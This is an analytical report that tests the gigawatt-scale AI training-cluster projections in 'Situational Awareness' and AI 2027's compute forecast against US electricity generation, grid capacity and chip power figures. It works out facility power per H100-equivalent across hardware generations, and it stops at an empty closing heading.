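# The electricity that AI scenarios assume: gigawatt-scale clusters checked against power supply

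## Scenarios, clusters and the units of electric power

Companies train and run large AI models in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips draw electricity while they run, as does the equipment that cools and connects them. In 2022 the largest installation for training a single model used about as much power as a small town. In some widely read accounts of the coming years, one installation uses as much power as a US state by about 2028, and more than the Texas grid has ever carried by about 2030. Installations that large would need power plants, transmission lines and transformers, all of which take years to build.

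This report examines scenario narratives, which describe how events might unfold, with dates attached and each step leading to the next. An ordinary forecast gives a range or a probability for one quantity, whereas a scenario narrative follows a single path through many quantities, usually with a warning that reality will differ in the details. Outsiders can check a narrative because it gives dates and quantities.

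*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, argues that AI systems able to do an AI researcher's job could plausibly exist by 2027. Its chapter on computing, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, extrapolates the growth of the largest training clusters to around 2030, when one would draw about 100 gigawatts.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Its supplement on computing, *Compute Forecast* by co-author Dean (2025), projects that the leading company will use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027.

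Aschenbrenner labels his figures back-of-the-envelope, and Dean warns that the public information behind his is scarce and uncertain.

### Power, energy and load

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy, measured here in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Energy is the total used over a period of time, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW load that runs for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. Situational Awareness compares 100 MW to the demand of 100,000 average homes, so 1 GW is about the demand of a million homes, or the output of one large nuclear reactor.

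People often confuse power with energy. The watt is a measure of power, but even the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, describes it as "a measure of energy" in *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, a page that introduces these units to the public. The difference matters because a utility must size its plants and wires for the hour of highest power, while its fuel bill depends on the energy used over the year.

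A data centre's power can be stated as IT power or facility power. IT power is what the chips, servers and networking draw. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses, and is the amount a power supplier has to provide. Nvidia's H100, which became the usual AI chip for comparisons, draws 700 watts alone, and Aschenbrenner cites an estimate of about 1,400 watts per chip when cooling, networking and storage are included. A hundred thousand H100s would need 70 MW for the chips and about 140 MW for the site, with IT power somewhere between. An announced "one-gigawatt" campus contains less computing if the gigawatt covers the whole facility than if it covers only the IT equipment.

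Power plants also have both a nameplate capacity, which is their maximum rated output, and an average output, which is what they deliver over the year. The gap between the two varies widely by type of plant. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 151 GW of large-scale solar capacity, which produced 6.7% of the year's electricity by the EIA's count. That is an average of about 34 GW, between a fifth and a quarter of the maximum. For nuclear plants the share is about nine-tenths. A gigawatt of solar panels therefore cannot run a gigawatt data centre around the clock without storage or other plants. Firm power is supply that engineers can rely on at any hour, including the hours of highest demand.

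The load factor is a similar ratio for customers, their average use divided by their maximum use. Demand in the Lower 48 states (all but Alaska and Hawaii) reached 759 GW on 29 July 2025, a record at the time, according to EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July*. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, put output in those states at 4,347 TWh over the 12 months to 4 July 2026 in *America's Electric Grid Delivered Record-Breaking Output as Heat Dome Blanketed the Nation* (2026). That is an average of about 496 GW, which gives those states a load factor of about 65%. If the summer of 2026 brought a higher peak, the true figure is slightly lower.

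Aschenbrenner's energy figures assume a load factor of 100%, meaning that a data centre runs at full power all year. Such a load could use plants that stand idle on a mild spring night, but on the summer afternoon when demand peaks, it adds its full amount to a system with little spare capacity. PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people in the mid-Atlantic region, had such an afternoon on 2 July 2026, when demand reached 162 GW. Storrow (2026), in *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*, reports that demand would probably have passed the 2006 record of 165 GW if PJM had not paid large customers to cut their use.

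### How large the US system is

The same scenario can look alarming or modest depending on which of these quantities one uses to measure the size of the US electricity system.

Aschenbrenner's benchmark is annual US electricity production, which he puts at about 4,250 TWh. Dividing by 8.76 gives an average output of about 485 GW. The EIA counts 4,429 TWh for 2025, or about 506 GW on average, a record and 2.8% more than in 2024. Rooftop panels and other small solar systems added some 93 TWh. EIA data show hardly any growth from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s.

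US electricity consumption is growing again, though slowly compared with the scenarios. In November 2026 the EIA expected it to rise from 4,216 TWh in 2025 to 4,306 TWh in 2026, according to CNA's *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*. (Consumption is lower than generation mainly because the wires lose some energy as heat.) The national increase of 90 TWh, from all causes, is equivalent to about 10 GW running all year, which is roughly what Dean gives to one company.

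Dean measures against capacity instead, which is far larger, at roughly 1,300 GW. EIA's *Existing Capacity by Producer Type, 2024* gives the official nameplate total for the end of 2024 as 1,325 GW. Most of the agency's publications use net summer capacity, the output that plants can sustain in summer conditions, which was 1,230 GW at that date and 1,281 GW a year later. The best available count of nameplate capacity at the end of 2025 is 1,370 GW, from the association of publicly owned utilities' *America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (Tillmann, 2026). That total includes about 8 GW in Puerto Rico and other territories and leaves out 48 GW of batteries and similar storage, which hold electricity but don't produce it.

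The table compares two loads with each of these measures: 50 GW, Dean's projection for all AI data centres in the United States at the end of 2027, and 100 GW, Aschenbrenner's projected cluster for about 2030. Each percentage is the load divided by the measure.

| Measure of the US system | Size (GW) | 50 GW as a share | 100 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output at 4,250 TWh a year | 485 | 10.3% | 20.6% |
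| Average output in 2025 | 506 | 9.9% | 19.8% |
| Peak demand, Lower 48, July 2025 | 759 | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Net summer capacity, end of 2025 | 1,281 | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Nameplate capacity, end of 2024 | 1,325 | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Nameplate capacity, end of 2025 | 1,370 | 3.6% | 7.3% |

Dean reports 50 GW as around 3.5% of projected US capacity, but it is about a tenth of US production. Aschenbrenner uses production, describing his 100 GW as more than 20% of it. Comparing the two percentages directly makes Aschenbrenner's scenario appear to need nearly six times as much power as Dean's, when it needs twice as much.

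For a load that runs day and night, average output is the better denominator. The country's plants together deliver only about 40% of their capacity over a year, partly because wind and solar plants depend on the weather and partly because many gas and oil plants exist only to cover the peaks. Most of the other 60% is therefore not available to supply new load. The comparison with average output overstates the burden a little. Dean's figures are for the data centres' maximum draw, and at 80% of that maximum, 50 GW of data centres would take about 8% of 2025 output. The 2025 totals also already include some of that load, since AI data centres were running then. Peak demand and firm capacity matter more than the figures at either end of the table for judging whether the grid can meet demand in July.

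However, the US has several large grids and many regional operators, and a data centre's demand is often much larger relative to the local peak than to the national one. Most of Texas runs on its own grid, operated by ERCOT. EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026) gives the highest hourly load there as 91.1 GW, on 22 July 2026, which is less than a 100 GW cluster would draw. New York State peaked at around 31 GW during the July heat wave, according to preliminary figures cited by Storrow, so a 10 GW cluster there would equal nearly a third of that peak.

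### Training, inference and three sizes of AI computing

AI chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Thousands of chips process the training data together and continually exchange results, so engineers normally place them near each other and connect them with very fast links. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. One request needs only a small group of chips, so an operator can spread inference over many buildings, wherever power is available. The two kinds of work partly overlap, since developers also run models to generate data for training the next ones.

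A training cluster is a set of chips linked closely enough to train one model together. It is usually much smaller than the fleet of the company that uses it, which also has to serve customers and run experiments. That fleet is in turn a fraction of the world's AI chips. Dean estimates the size of all three at the end of 2024, taking OpenAI as the company. He counts in H100-equivalents, which express computing capacity as the number of H100 chips with the same processing performance. OpenAI seemed to have one cluster of about 100,000 H100s. Its fleet, mostly rented from Microsoft with more from Oracle and CoreWeave, came to about 460,000 H100-equivalents, and the world had 8.5 million. At roughly one kilowatt each, Dean's average for 2024, that is 0.1 GW for the cluster, just under 0.5 GW for the fleet and about 9 GW for the world.

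Aschenbrenner's and Dean's 10 GW figures cover different things. Aschenbrenner's, for about 2028, is the power of a single training cluster. Dean's, for December 2027, is the leading company's total power use. Dean expects only about a fifth of that company's computing to go to training runs, with most of the rest going to experiments, generating data and serving customers. If power divides in the same proportions as computing, the training share is about 2 GW. For a single cluster, then, Aschenbrenner's path is several times steeper than Dean's.

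The size of a company's fleet also depends on whether one counts the chips it owns or the chips it uses. In Dean's projection, the leading company uses 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2027 but owns about 6%. It rents the rest, and the owners of those chips have to secure the power for them.

Dean projects about 60 GW worldwide at the end of 2027, including 50 GW in the United States. He derives the number of chips from factory output and describes this part of his work as relatively independent of the AI 2027 story, while his account of how the leading company uses its chips depends on the story much more. The world generated 31.8 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to EIA data reported in WAM's *Global electricity generation more than doubled from 2000 to 2025* (2026). That averages about 3,600 GW, so 60 GW would be under 2% of it. *Situational Awareness*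 is much more aggressive about worldwide use too, projecting that, beyond the 100 GW cluster, AI will use the equivalent of all US electricity production by about 2030.

The three scales pose different problems for power suppliers. A single cluster needs its gigawatts in one place, or in a few places joined by very fast links. A company can divide its fleet among dozens of sites and choose regions with spare power, and the world's chips can go to whichever countries build power plants fastest.

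### How to test a scenario against the power supply

The test is whether plants, wires and equipment can deliver the facility power that a scenario needs by each of its dates. To calculate that power, we first determine whether the scenario's figure for that date describes a cluster, a company or the world.

The time it takes to build power plants matters as much as their capacity. Aschenbrenner considers power probably the biggest supply-side constraint. He puts construction at about two years for a combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in a turbine and generates more power from the waste heat, and a decade for a large nuclear reactor. At that pace, a reactor begun in the month he published would start up in 2034, about four years too late for his 100-gigawatt cluster. A gas plant begun that month could have been running by mid-2026 if a manufacturer had a turbine to sell and the site had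 a pipeline.

Aschenbrenner and Dean both calculate power by multiplying the number of chips by the watts each chip needs.

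## How a stock of chips is converted into gigawatts

That multiplication is the shorter of two ways to calculate power. The other is to work out how much power the hardware must draw to finish a training run's calculations in the time available, which gives the power of that run alone.

### Counting chips

The chip-count formula is:

facility power = number of H100e × watts of facility power per H100e

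Aschenbrenner's cluster for about 2030 has 100 million H100e, which is also Dean's estimate of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027. At 1.4 kW each, the estimate for the H100 that Aschenbrenner cites in Situational Awareness, they need 140 GW. He uses 1 kW, a round number that allows for some improvement in later chips, and gets 100 GW. At 0.55 kW, Dean's figure for 2027, the same amount of computing needs 55 GW.

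An H100e is a unit of speed, so watts per H100e fall whenever a new chip's speed rises proportionally more than its power. The research institute Epoch AI defines the unit in its *Methodology* as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers (FP8). Dean instead multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number. The two definitions agree for the H100 but can differ for newer chips, which gain much of their speed by working with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia lists the same FP8 speed for its GB300 rack as for the older GB200, but the lower of the two 4-bit (FP4) speeds it lists for each rack rises from 720 to 1,080 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations per second). The GB300 is therefore no faster than the GB200 by Epoch AI's definition but 50% faster by Dean's.

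Epoch AI gets from chips to facility power in two steps:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The factor of 1.14 covers equipment outside the AI servers, such as storage and network switches. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence about a particular site.

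### Where the watts go

The 1.4 kW figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, start with a server of eight H100s that draws about 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. Of that, the chip itself draws 700 W, and its share of the server's processors, memory, network cards and the switches that link the chips draws 575 W. Storage, management servers and the wider network bring the total to 1,389 W per chip.

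All of that is IT power. Cooling and electrical losses are extra, though Aschenbrenner treats the figure as including cooling. With the PUE of 1.25 that Patel and colleagues use in their example, the facility needs about 1,740 W for each H100. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 174 MW, rather than the 140 MW implied by Aschenbrenner's reading.

Nvidia sells Blackwell, the generation after the H100, as a complete rack called the GB200 NVL72. According to Nvidia, the rack holds 72 GPUs (the AI chips) and 36 ordinary processors in 18 compute trays, along with nine trays of switches and the power supplies. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists six network cards and five drives in each compute tray. The rack draws about 120 kW, according to an Nvidia presentation reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL*. In specifications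 that Andy Sun compiled from press coverage, two GPUs and their processor draw up to 2.7 kW, including 1.2 kW for each GPU. At those rates, the GPUs would use about 86 kW of the 120, the processors 11 kW, and the switches, network cards, drives and power conversion the remaining 23 kW.

Nvidia lists both 720 and 360 petaFLOP/s for the rack's FP8 speed. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia's headline speeds normally assume "sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the number and does not apply to most uses. At the lower speed, the rack is equal to 182 H100s, which works out to 660 W per H100-equivalent.

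Nvidia rates a rack of its next generation, Vera Rubin, at 227 kW in the maximum-performance setting. The industry site Hashrate Index gives about 230 kW for that setting and 190 kW for a more efficient one. The cloud company Spheron traces both figures to a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. Hashrate Index puts the rack's training speed at 2.5 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸ operations per second) in a 4-bit format. Weighting by bits, as Dean's measure does, makes this equivalent to 1.25 exaFLOP/s in FP8, or 632 H100e.

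The table applies Epoch AI's overheads, with a peak PUE of 1.2, to all three systems.

| System | Rated power | H100e | Watts per H100e, servers only | Facility watts per H100e | Facility power for 100 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 10.2 kW | 8 | 1,275 | 1,740 | 174 GW |
| GB200 rack (Blackwell) | 120 kW | 182 | 660 | 900 | 90 GW |
| Vera Rubin rack | 227 kW | 632 | 360 | 490 | 49 GW |

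The Vera Rubin row is the least certain, because developers who cannot train in 4 bits get less speed from the same rack and so need more watts per H100e. A peak PUE of 1.4 would raise every facility figure by a sixth.

Aschenbrenner's 1 kW is reasonable for a facility full of Blackwell racks. Dean's 0.55 kW comes from a projected Rubin chip that draws about 3,300 W of data-centre power and does the work of six H100s. That power figure is low for a whole facility, since the Vera Rubin rack alone draws about 3,150 W per GPU and the facility about 4,300 W. But by bit-weighted speed, each Rubin GPU is equivalent to nearly nine H100s, not six. These differences almost cancel, so his 0.55 kW is close to the 0.49 kW in the table.

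### How fast efficiency improves

Dean assumes that operations per watt improve by a factor of 1.26 each year, based on a trend from Epoch AI. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for the non-profit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives two estimates of this trend. The first, from Hobbhahn and colleagues, is 26% a year across 47 GPUs released between 2010 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 23–29%. The second is 40% a year, with a range of 30–60%, based on nine widely used AI chips released since 2019. The estimate from the larger set is statistically firmer, but the smaller set may better represent the chips that AI companies buy. Over six years, 26% a year multiplies efficiency by 4 and 40% a year multiplies it by 7.5.

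These estimates cover chips alone. EPRI estimates that the Blackwell GPU improved on the H100 by about 27% a year. The complete systems in the table improved by a factor of 1.9 in roughly two years, or 39% a year, partly because their supporting equipment uses less power relative to the GPUs. An H100 server needs 82 W of other hardware for every 100 W of GPU, while a GB200 rack needs 39 W.

That saving may not recur. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives 2.3 kW for the Rubin GPU, up from 1.8 kW. If that report is right, the new rack's other hardware draws 37 W per 100 W of GPU power, hardly better than Blackwell. There is also little left to save on cooling. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that liquid cooling could cut PUE by 0.2–0.3, and PUE cannot go below 1. Further gains will have to come mostly from the chips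 and from shorter number formats. EPRI expects physical limits on chips to matter only after at least a decade.

### Old chips raise the average

A company's fleet contains several generations of chips, so it draws more power per H100e on average than the newest chips do. Dean projects 29 GW for 40 million H100e at the end of 2026, an average of 725 W, and 62 GW for 100 million a year later, an average of 620 W. The 60 million added during 2027 therefore account for 33 GW, or 550 W each. The average for the whole stock is 13% higher than that. Multiplying all 100 million by 550 W would underestimate demand by about 7 GW, the output of several large power plants.

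The penalty is modest because Dean's stock grows so fast that most of it is less than a year old. If chip production stopped growing and companies kept each chip for four years, each year's chips would make up a quarter of the stock. At 26% improvement a year, the stock's average power per unit of computing would be about 46% above that of the newest chips. A slowdown in chip purchases would therefore leave the fleet less efficient, and companies could save power by replacing old chips early.

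### Rated, peak and average power

The figures so far are for rated power, which the facility must be able to supply, but actual use is usually lower. Operators allocate each rack enough power for credible peaks and equipment failures, as Nvidia explains, but the GPUs in a large fleet do not all reach their maximum at the same time. The company sells software that lets operators use the spare power to fit more computing within the same limit.

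Estimates of average use differ. Patel and colleagues assume that IT equipment draws 80% of its rated power on average. In their example, a cluster of 20,480 H100s has 28.4 MW of IT power. At 80% use and a PUE of 1.25, the facility also draws 28.4 MW on average, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Under these assumptions, 1.4 kW per H100 is a reasonable estimate of average facility draw, though Aschenbrenner presents it as the requirement. EPRI cites an estimate of about 70% average use for AI servers. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, put the annual electricity use of such a cluster at 1.59 TWh, or 181 MW on average. That is consistent with its 150 MW of IT equipment running at full power all year, plus about a fifth for cooling and losses.

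Together these numbers suggest a load factor between 70% and 100%, though none of them was metered at a working data centre. At those load factors, a gigawatt of rated facility power would use between 6.1 and 8.8 TWh a year. Even 70% is above the US grid's load factor of 65%.

Training is usually near the top of that range. Patel and colleagues note that it keeps chips closer to their rated power than ordinary data-centre work does. Power use for inference rises and falls with the number of requests, unless the operator runs other work when requests are low.

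Epoch AI cites an average PUE of 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more and 1.09 for Google's in 2025. The peak ratio is slightly higher than the average because hot days need more cooling. That extra load comes in the same summer hours when other electricity demand is highest.

### Starting from a training run

The second method uses this formula:

power = total operations ÷ (run length × utilisation × operations per joule)

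A joule is the energy of one watt for one second, so run length is in seconds. Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. EPRI puts it at 30–40% for large training runs. It is this low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. They still draw a lot of power while they wait, so a run can have 35% utilisation and an 80% load factor.

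Grok 3, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, gives a worked example. EPRI estimates that its training took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations on at least 100,000 H100s, over perhaps 120 days, or 1.04 × 10⁷ seconds. On 16-bit numbers an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 1.5 kW per chip in a large cluster, that is 6.6 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. Patel and Nishball report utilisation of up to 40% in this format. The formula gives:

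4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.04 × 10⁷ × 0.40 × 6.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 146 MW

EPRI gives the cluster's peak capacity as 150 MW, which matches the calculated figure. This supports the arithmetic more than the estimate, since outsiders usually infer the number of operations in a run from its hardware and duration. Patel and Nishball count the 150 MW for a cluster this size as IT power alone, in which case the whole facility would draw more.

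The power needed for a given amount of computation also depends on the number format and the type of training. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers (FP8) as on 16-bit numbers, but the best utilisation falls from 40% to 35%, so a developer gets 1.75 times as many operations from the same power. In FP8, 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Dean assumes 35% utilisation for pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and 20% for post-training, which refines its behaviour. The same number of operations therefore needs 1.75 times as much power in post-training.

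A longer training run needs less power because the same computation is spread over more time. But developers are unlikely to extend runs beyond 14–15 months, according to an analysis by Sevilla and colleagues that EPRI cites, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would finish at the same time with a better model.

The formula also works for growth rates. With training operations growing fourfold each year, run length by 26% and efficiency by 40%, power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.40), or about 2.3, each year. EPRI bases its forecasts of training-run power on this relation.

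### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how much the power figure changes when one input moves across its published range and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Range | Largest power ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations in a run | one year of growth at 4.2 times a year | 4.2 |
| Chip generation, for a fixed number of H100e | H100 to Vera Rubin | 3.5 |
| Run length | 90 to 180 days | 2.0 |
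| Utilisation in training | 20% to 40% | 2.0 |
| Efficiency trend over six years | 26% to 40% a year | 1.9 |
| Load factor (average power only) | 70% to 100% | 1.4 |
| PUE | 1.09 to 1.44 | 1.3 |

For a fixed number of H100e, the chip generation affects power far more than cooling or load factor does. A scenario's forecast of the number of H100e matters just as much. Aschenbrenner's largest cluster grows tenfold every two years, so getting the date wrong by one year changes the power by a factor of about 3.2, even if the watts per H100e are right.

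More efficient chips will reduce power use only if developers keep the amount of computing fixed. Aschenbrenner expects them to respond to a breakthrough in efficiency by doing more computing with the same power. EPRI also considers this possible, particularly if power limits the size of a run. A company that has secured 1 GW has a strong reason to use all of it, since by the figures above a facility of that size can hold about 570,000 H100e using H100s, 1.1 million using Blackwell chips or 2 million using Vera Rubin chips.

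## Situational Awareness and the path from 10 megawatts to 100 gigawatts

Aschenbrenner's forecast begins with the cluster that trained GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. Public estimates put that cluster at about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. He counts an H100 as two to three A100s, which makes the cluster roughly 10,000 H100e, and he dates it to August 2022, when the model finished training. From there he extends a growth trend to the end of the decade. The approximate figures in Situational Awareness for the largest training cluster are:

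| Year | H100e | Cost | Power | His comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam, or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | more than 20% of US electricity production |

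In Situational Awareness, the cluster grows by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year, which multiplies it by 10,000 over eight years. Its power use grows just as fast because Situational Awareness allows 1 kW per H100-equivalent (H100e) in every year.

Situational Awareness takes a trend in training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, and applies it to the number of chips. The two grow at the same rate only if training runs stay the same length. EPRI finds that runs have been getting 25–50% longer each year, so the number of chips developers need has grown more slowly than training compute.

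The energy sums in Situational Awareness are correct, but its 100 GW figure is much less certain. A 10 GW cluster running at full power all year uses 87.6 TWh, slightly less than Washington State's 92 TWh. A 100 GW cluster uses 876 TWh, or 20.6% of US production on the paper's figure. At a load factor of 70%, the bottom of the range for AI data centres, it would use 613 TWh, or about 14%.

### One kilowatt per H100e

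Aschenbrenner expects only limited efficiency gains once designers have specialised their chips for AI and adopted the shortest workable number formats, because most gains must then come from chip manufacturing, which improves slowly. Cooling, networking and storage also keep drawing power. But one of his own examples departs from the flat rate: a rumoured 1 GW cluster in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100e, which works out to 0.71 kW each.

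The next table uses his H100e counts but replaces the flat rate with the facility power each generation of hardware needs. The 2022 row uses EPRI's estimate that GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW. The rows for 2024 to 2028 use the rates calculated above for H100 servers, Blackwell racks and Vera Rubin racks. The 2030 row assumes two more years of improvement at 26–40% a year.

| Year | Hardware | kW per H100e | Power at that rate | Aschenbrenner's power |
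|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A100 | 2.2 | 22 MW | 10 MW |
| 2024 | H100 | 1.74 | 174 MW | 100 MW |
| 2026 | Blackwell | 0.90 | 0.9 GW | 1 GW |
| 2028 | Vera Rubin | 0.49 | 4.9 GW | 10 GW |
| 2030 | later chips | 0.25–0.31 | 25–31 GW | 100 GW |

The flat rate is too low for the early clusters, about right for 2026 and too high afterwards. The computing he projects for 2030 would need between a quarter and a third of his 100 GW. The 2024 row uses rated power, but average use in that generation was also above 1 kW per H100. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the successor to Grok 3, took 310 GWh and 246 million H100-hours, an average of about 1.26 kW per H100.

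Aschenbrenner argues that developers would use an efficiency breakthrough to do more computing with the same power. On that view, 100 GW in 2030 would power 320–400 million H100e. He also allows that his trillion-dollar cluster might have 4.5 orders of magnitude more computing capacity than GPT-4's cluster, rather than 4, which would bring it to about 316 million H100e.

However, this answer undercuts how he derived the 100 GW. He extrapolates the amount of computing from a trend and then converts it into power. If developers instead hold power fixed and let computing rise above the trend, the trend no longer explains why they would want 100 GW, and the explanation would have to be something else, such as the size of their budgets.

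His cost figures don't give that reason. A $500 million cluster drawing 22 MW costs about $23 billion per gigawatt, and at that price $1 trillion buys 44 GW. For $1 trillion to buy 100 GW, the cost per gigawatt would have to fall by more than half, although he expects data centres to become more expensive as companies pay for new power plants. He does assume that a dollar buys about 35% more computing each year, while the power needed for that computing stays the same.

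Past growth also conflicts with his projection. EPRI finds that from 2018 the computing used to train the largest models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, while the power used grew by a factor of 2.2. Aschenbrenner projects slower growth in computing and faster growth in power. Developers evidently used more efficient chips and longer runs both to do more computing and to limit their power needs. Power was easier to find in those years, so he could reply that developers will behave differently once it runs short. The incentive to use every gigawatt already secured affects how much computing a given site will hold, but we can't infer from it how large the sites will be.

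### What a higher starting point does to the slope

If GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW, power would have to grow 2.9-fold a year to reach 100 GW in 2030, instead of the 3.2-fold that Aschenbrenner's table implies. Growing from 22 MW in 2022 to his 1 GW in 2026 means multiplying by 45 in four years, or by 2.6 each year. Another four years at that rate would lead to 45 GW in 2030, less than half of the 100 GW in his table, even if his 2026 figure is exactly right.

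The first two years of the path fit this slower growth. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, which trained Grok 3, matched his count of 100,000 H100s for 2024, but its peak capacity of about 150 MW was 50% more than he projected. That is about seven times the power of GPT-4's cluster, whereas his rule gives a factor of ten over the roughly two years between the releases of GPT-4 and Grok 3.

The largest sites have grown more slowly still. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 (a 2.3-fold increase each year), whereas Aschenbrenner's cluster doubles about every seven months. The record covers whole sites, whatever work they do, so it does not measure training clusters directly.

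Epoch AI forecasts that the power demand of the largest training run will grow 2.2–2.9 times a year and reach 4–16 GW in 2030. That implies a starting point of about 80 MW in 2025, well below Colossus. Growth from 150 MW at the same rates would give roughly 8–31 GW. Epoch AI does not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, so these figures are estimates of demand. Even the highest, 31 GW, is less than a third of 100 GW.

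### The larger claim about all AI chips

The 100 GW cluster is the best-known figure in the essay, but Aschenbrenner makes a larger claim in a second table, which covers AI investment worldwide. He expects that investment to double every year. The last column here converts his percentages of US electricity production into average power, taking the total as 485 GW.

| Year | Annual investment | H100e shipped that year | Share of US electricity production | Equivalent in GW |
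|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10 |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 24 |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 97 |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 485 |

In a footnote, he says that not all of this load would be in the United States and that he uses US production only to give a sense of scale. Production of 4,250 TWh is about 13% of the electricity generated worldwide in 2025. If half the chips were in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes in its projections, they would need about 240 GW. Supplying them would mean raising US production by about half, which fits his statement that it must grow by tens of percent. Putting all the chips in the country would mean doubling it.

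Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how he converted chips into electricity, but his percentages of US electricity production match one year's chip shipments at 1 kW each. The 100 million H100e shipped in 2028 would draw 100 GW, and 20% of US production is 97 GW. Counting only one year's shipments leaves out older chips that are still running. If companies keep chips for four years while shipments double annually, the total in use is nearly twice the latest year's shipments.

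Aschenbrenner's estimate is too low because it omits older chips and too high because it assumes a flat 1 kW per chip. With Vera Rubin's 0.49 kW for chips sold in 2028, efficiency gains of 26–40% a year and a four-year life, the shipments he projects would need about 110–125 GW in 2028, somewhat more than he says. By 2030 they would need about 310–340 GW, or around two-thirds of US production. The claim therefore depends mostly on whether shipments reach hundreds of millions a year. Epoch AI considers a worldwide total of more than 100 GW plausible by 2030, which is about what Aschenbrenner expects one cluster to need.

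He also explains why electricity would run short before chip-making capacity does. Smartphones take close to half of the most advanced chips but sit idle most of the time, while data centres run their chips near full power around the clock. Moving chip production from phones to data centres would therefore raise electricity demand sharply, even if factories made the same number of chips.

Together, the two tables imply that the largest cluster's share of all AI power grows from 1–2% in 2024 to 4% in 2026, 10% in 2028 and 21% in 2030. Aschenbrenner's reason for the increase is that he expects the industry to consolidate into a few leading companies. Concentration was low in 2024 even within Meta, which he notes had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters. If the largest cluster's power and total AI power kept growing at the same rates after 2030, one cluster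 would use all the world's AI power by about 2034, so at least one of the rates has to change.

Retellings of the essay usually omit the worldwide electricity figure or get the cluster figure wrong. *Situational Awareness, Two Years Later* (2026), a blog post from Stock Alarm, which sells stock alerts, lists the $8 trillion of annual investment among Aschenbrenner's main predictions but not the electricity that goes with it. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) puts the trillion-dollar cluster at 40% of US electricity output, twice the essay's figure. Aschenbrenner is partly responsible for the omission, since the summary at the start of his chapter mentions only the 20% for the single cluster.

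### What Aschenbrenner leaves open

Aschenbrenner's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI able to do an AI researcher's job, doesn't depend on the 100 GW cluster. He thinks it "pretty likely" that AGI will need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less, the sum he associates with the 10 GW cluster for 2028. He writes that the trillion-dollar, 100 GW cluster might train and run systems far beyond human ability, or might be necessary for AGI if the problem turns out to be harder than he expects.

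Dubach (2026) writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the political argument of *Situational Awareness* requires AGI by 2027–28 on a 10 GW cluster. Aschenbrenner's wording allows for a smaller cluster. Dubach is right that the argument needs the early date, because the case for a government takeover of the AI companies depends on AGI arriving before other arrangements can form.

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner raises the possibility of spreading training over 100 locations, which he says would make the power much easier to find. Each location would need 1 GW of the 100 GW total. The country would still have to generate 876 TWh a year, but no single part of the grid would have to carry it all.

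He is more confident about supply, arguing that US natural gas could power even the 100 GW cluster. He now has a financial interest in the question, because he runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund based on the essay's ideas, and Fortune (2026) reports that the fund's February filings show large bets on power generation. Anyone can check the essay's arithmetic, but his judgement that the constraint "can, must, and will be solved" deserves more caution.

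### Later audits

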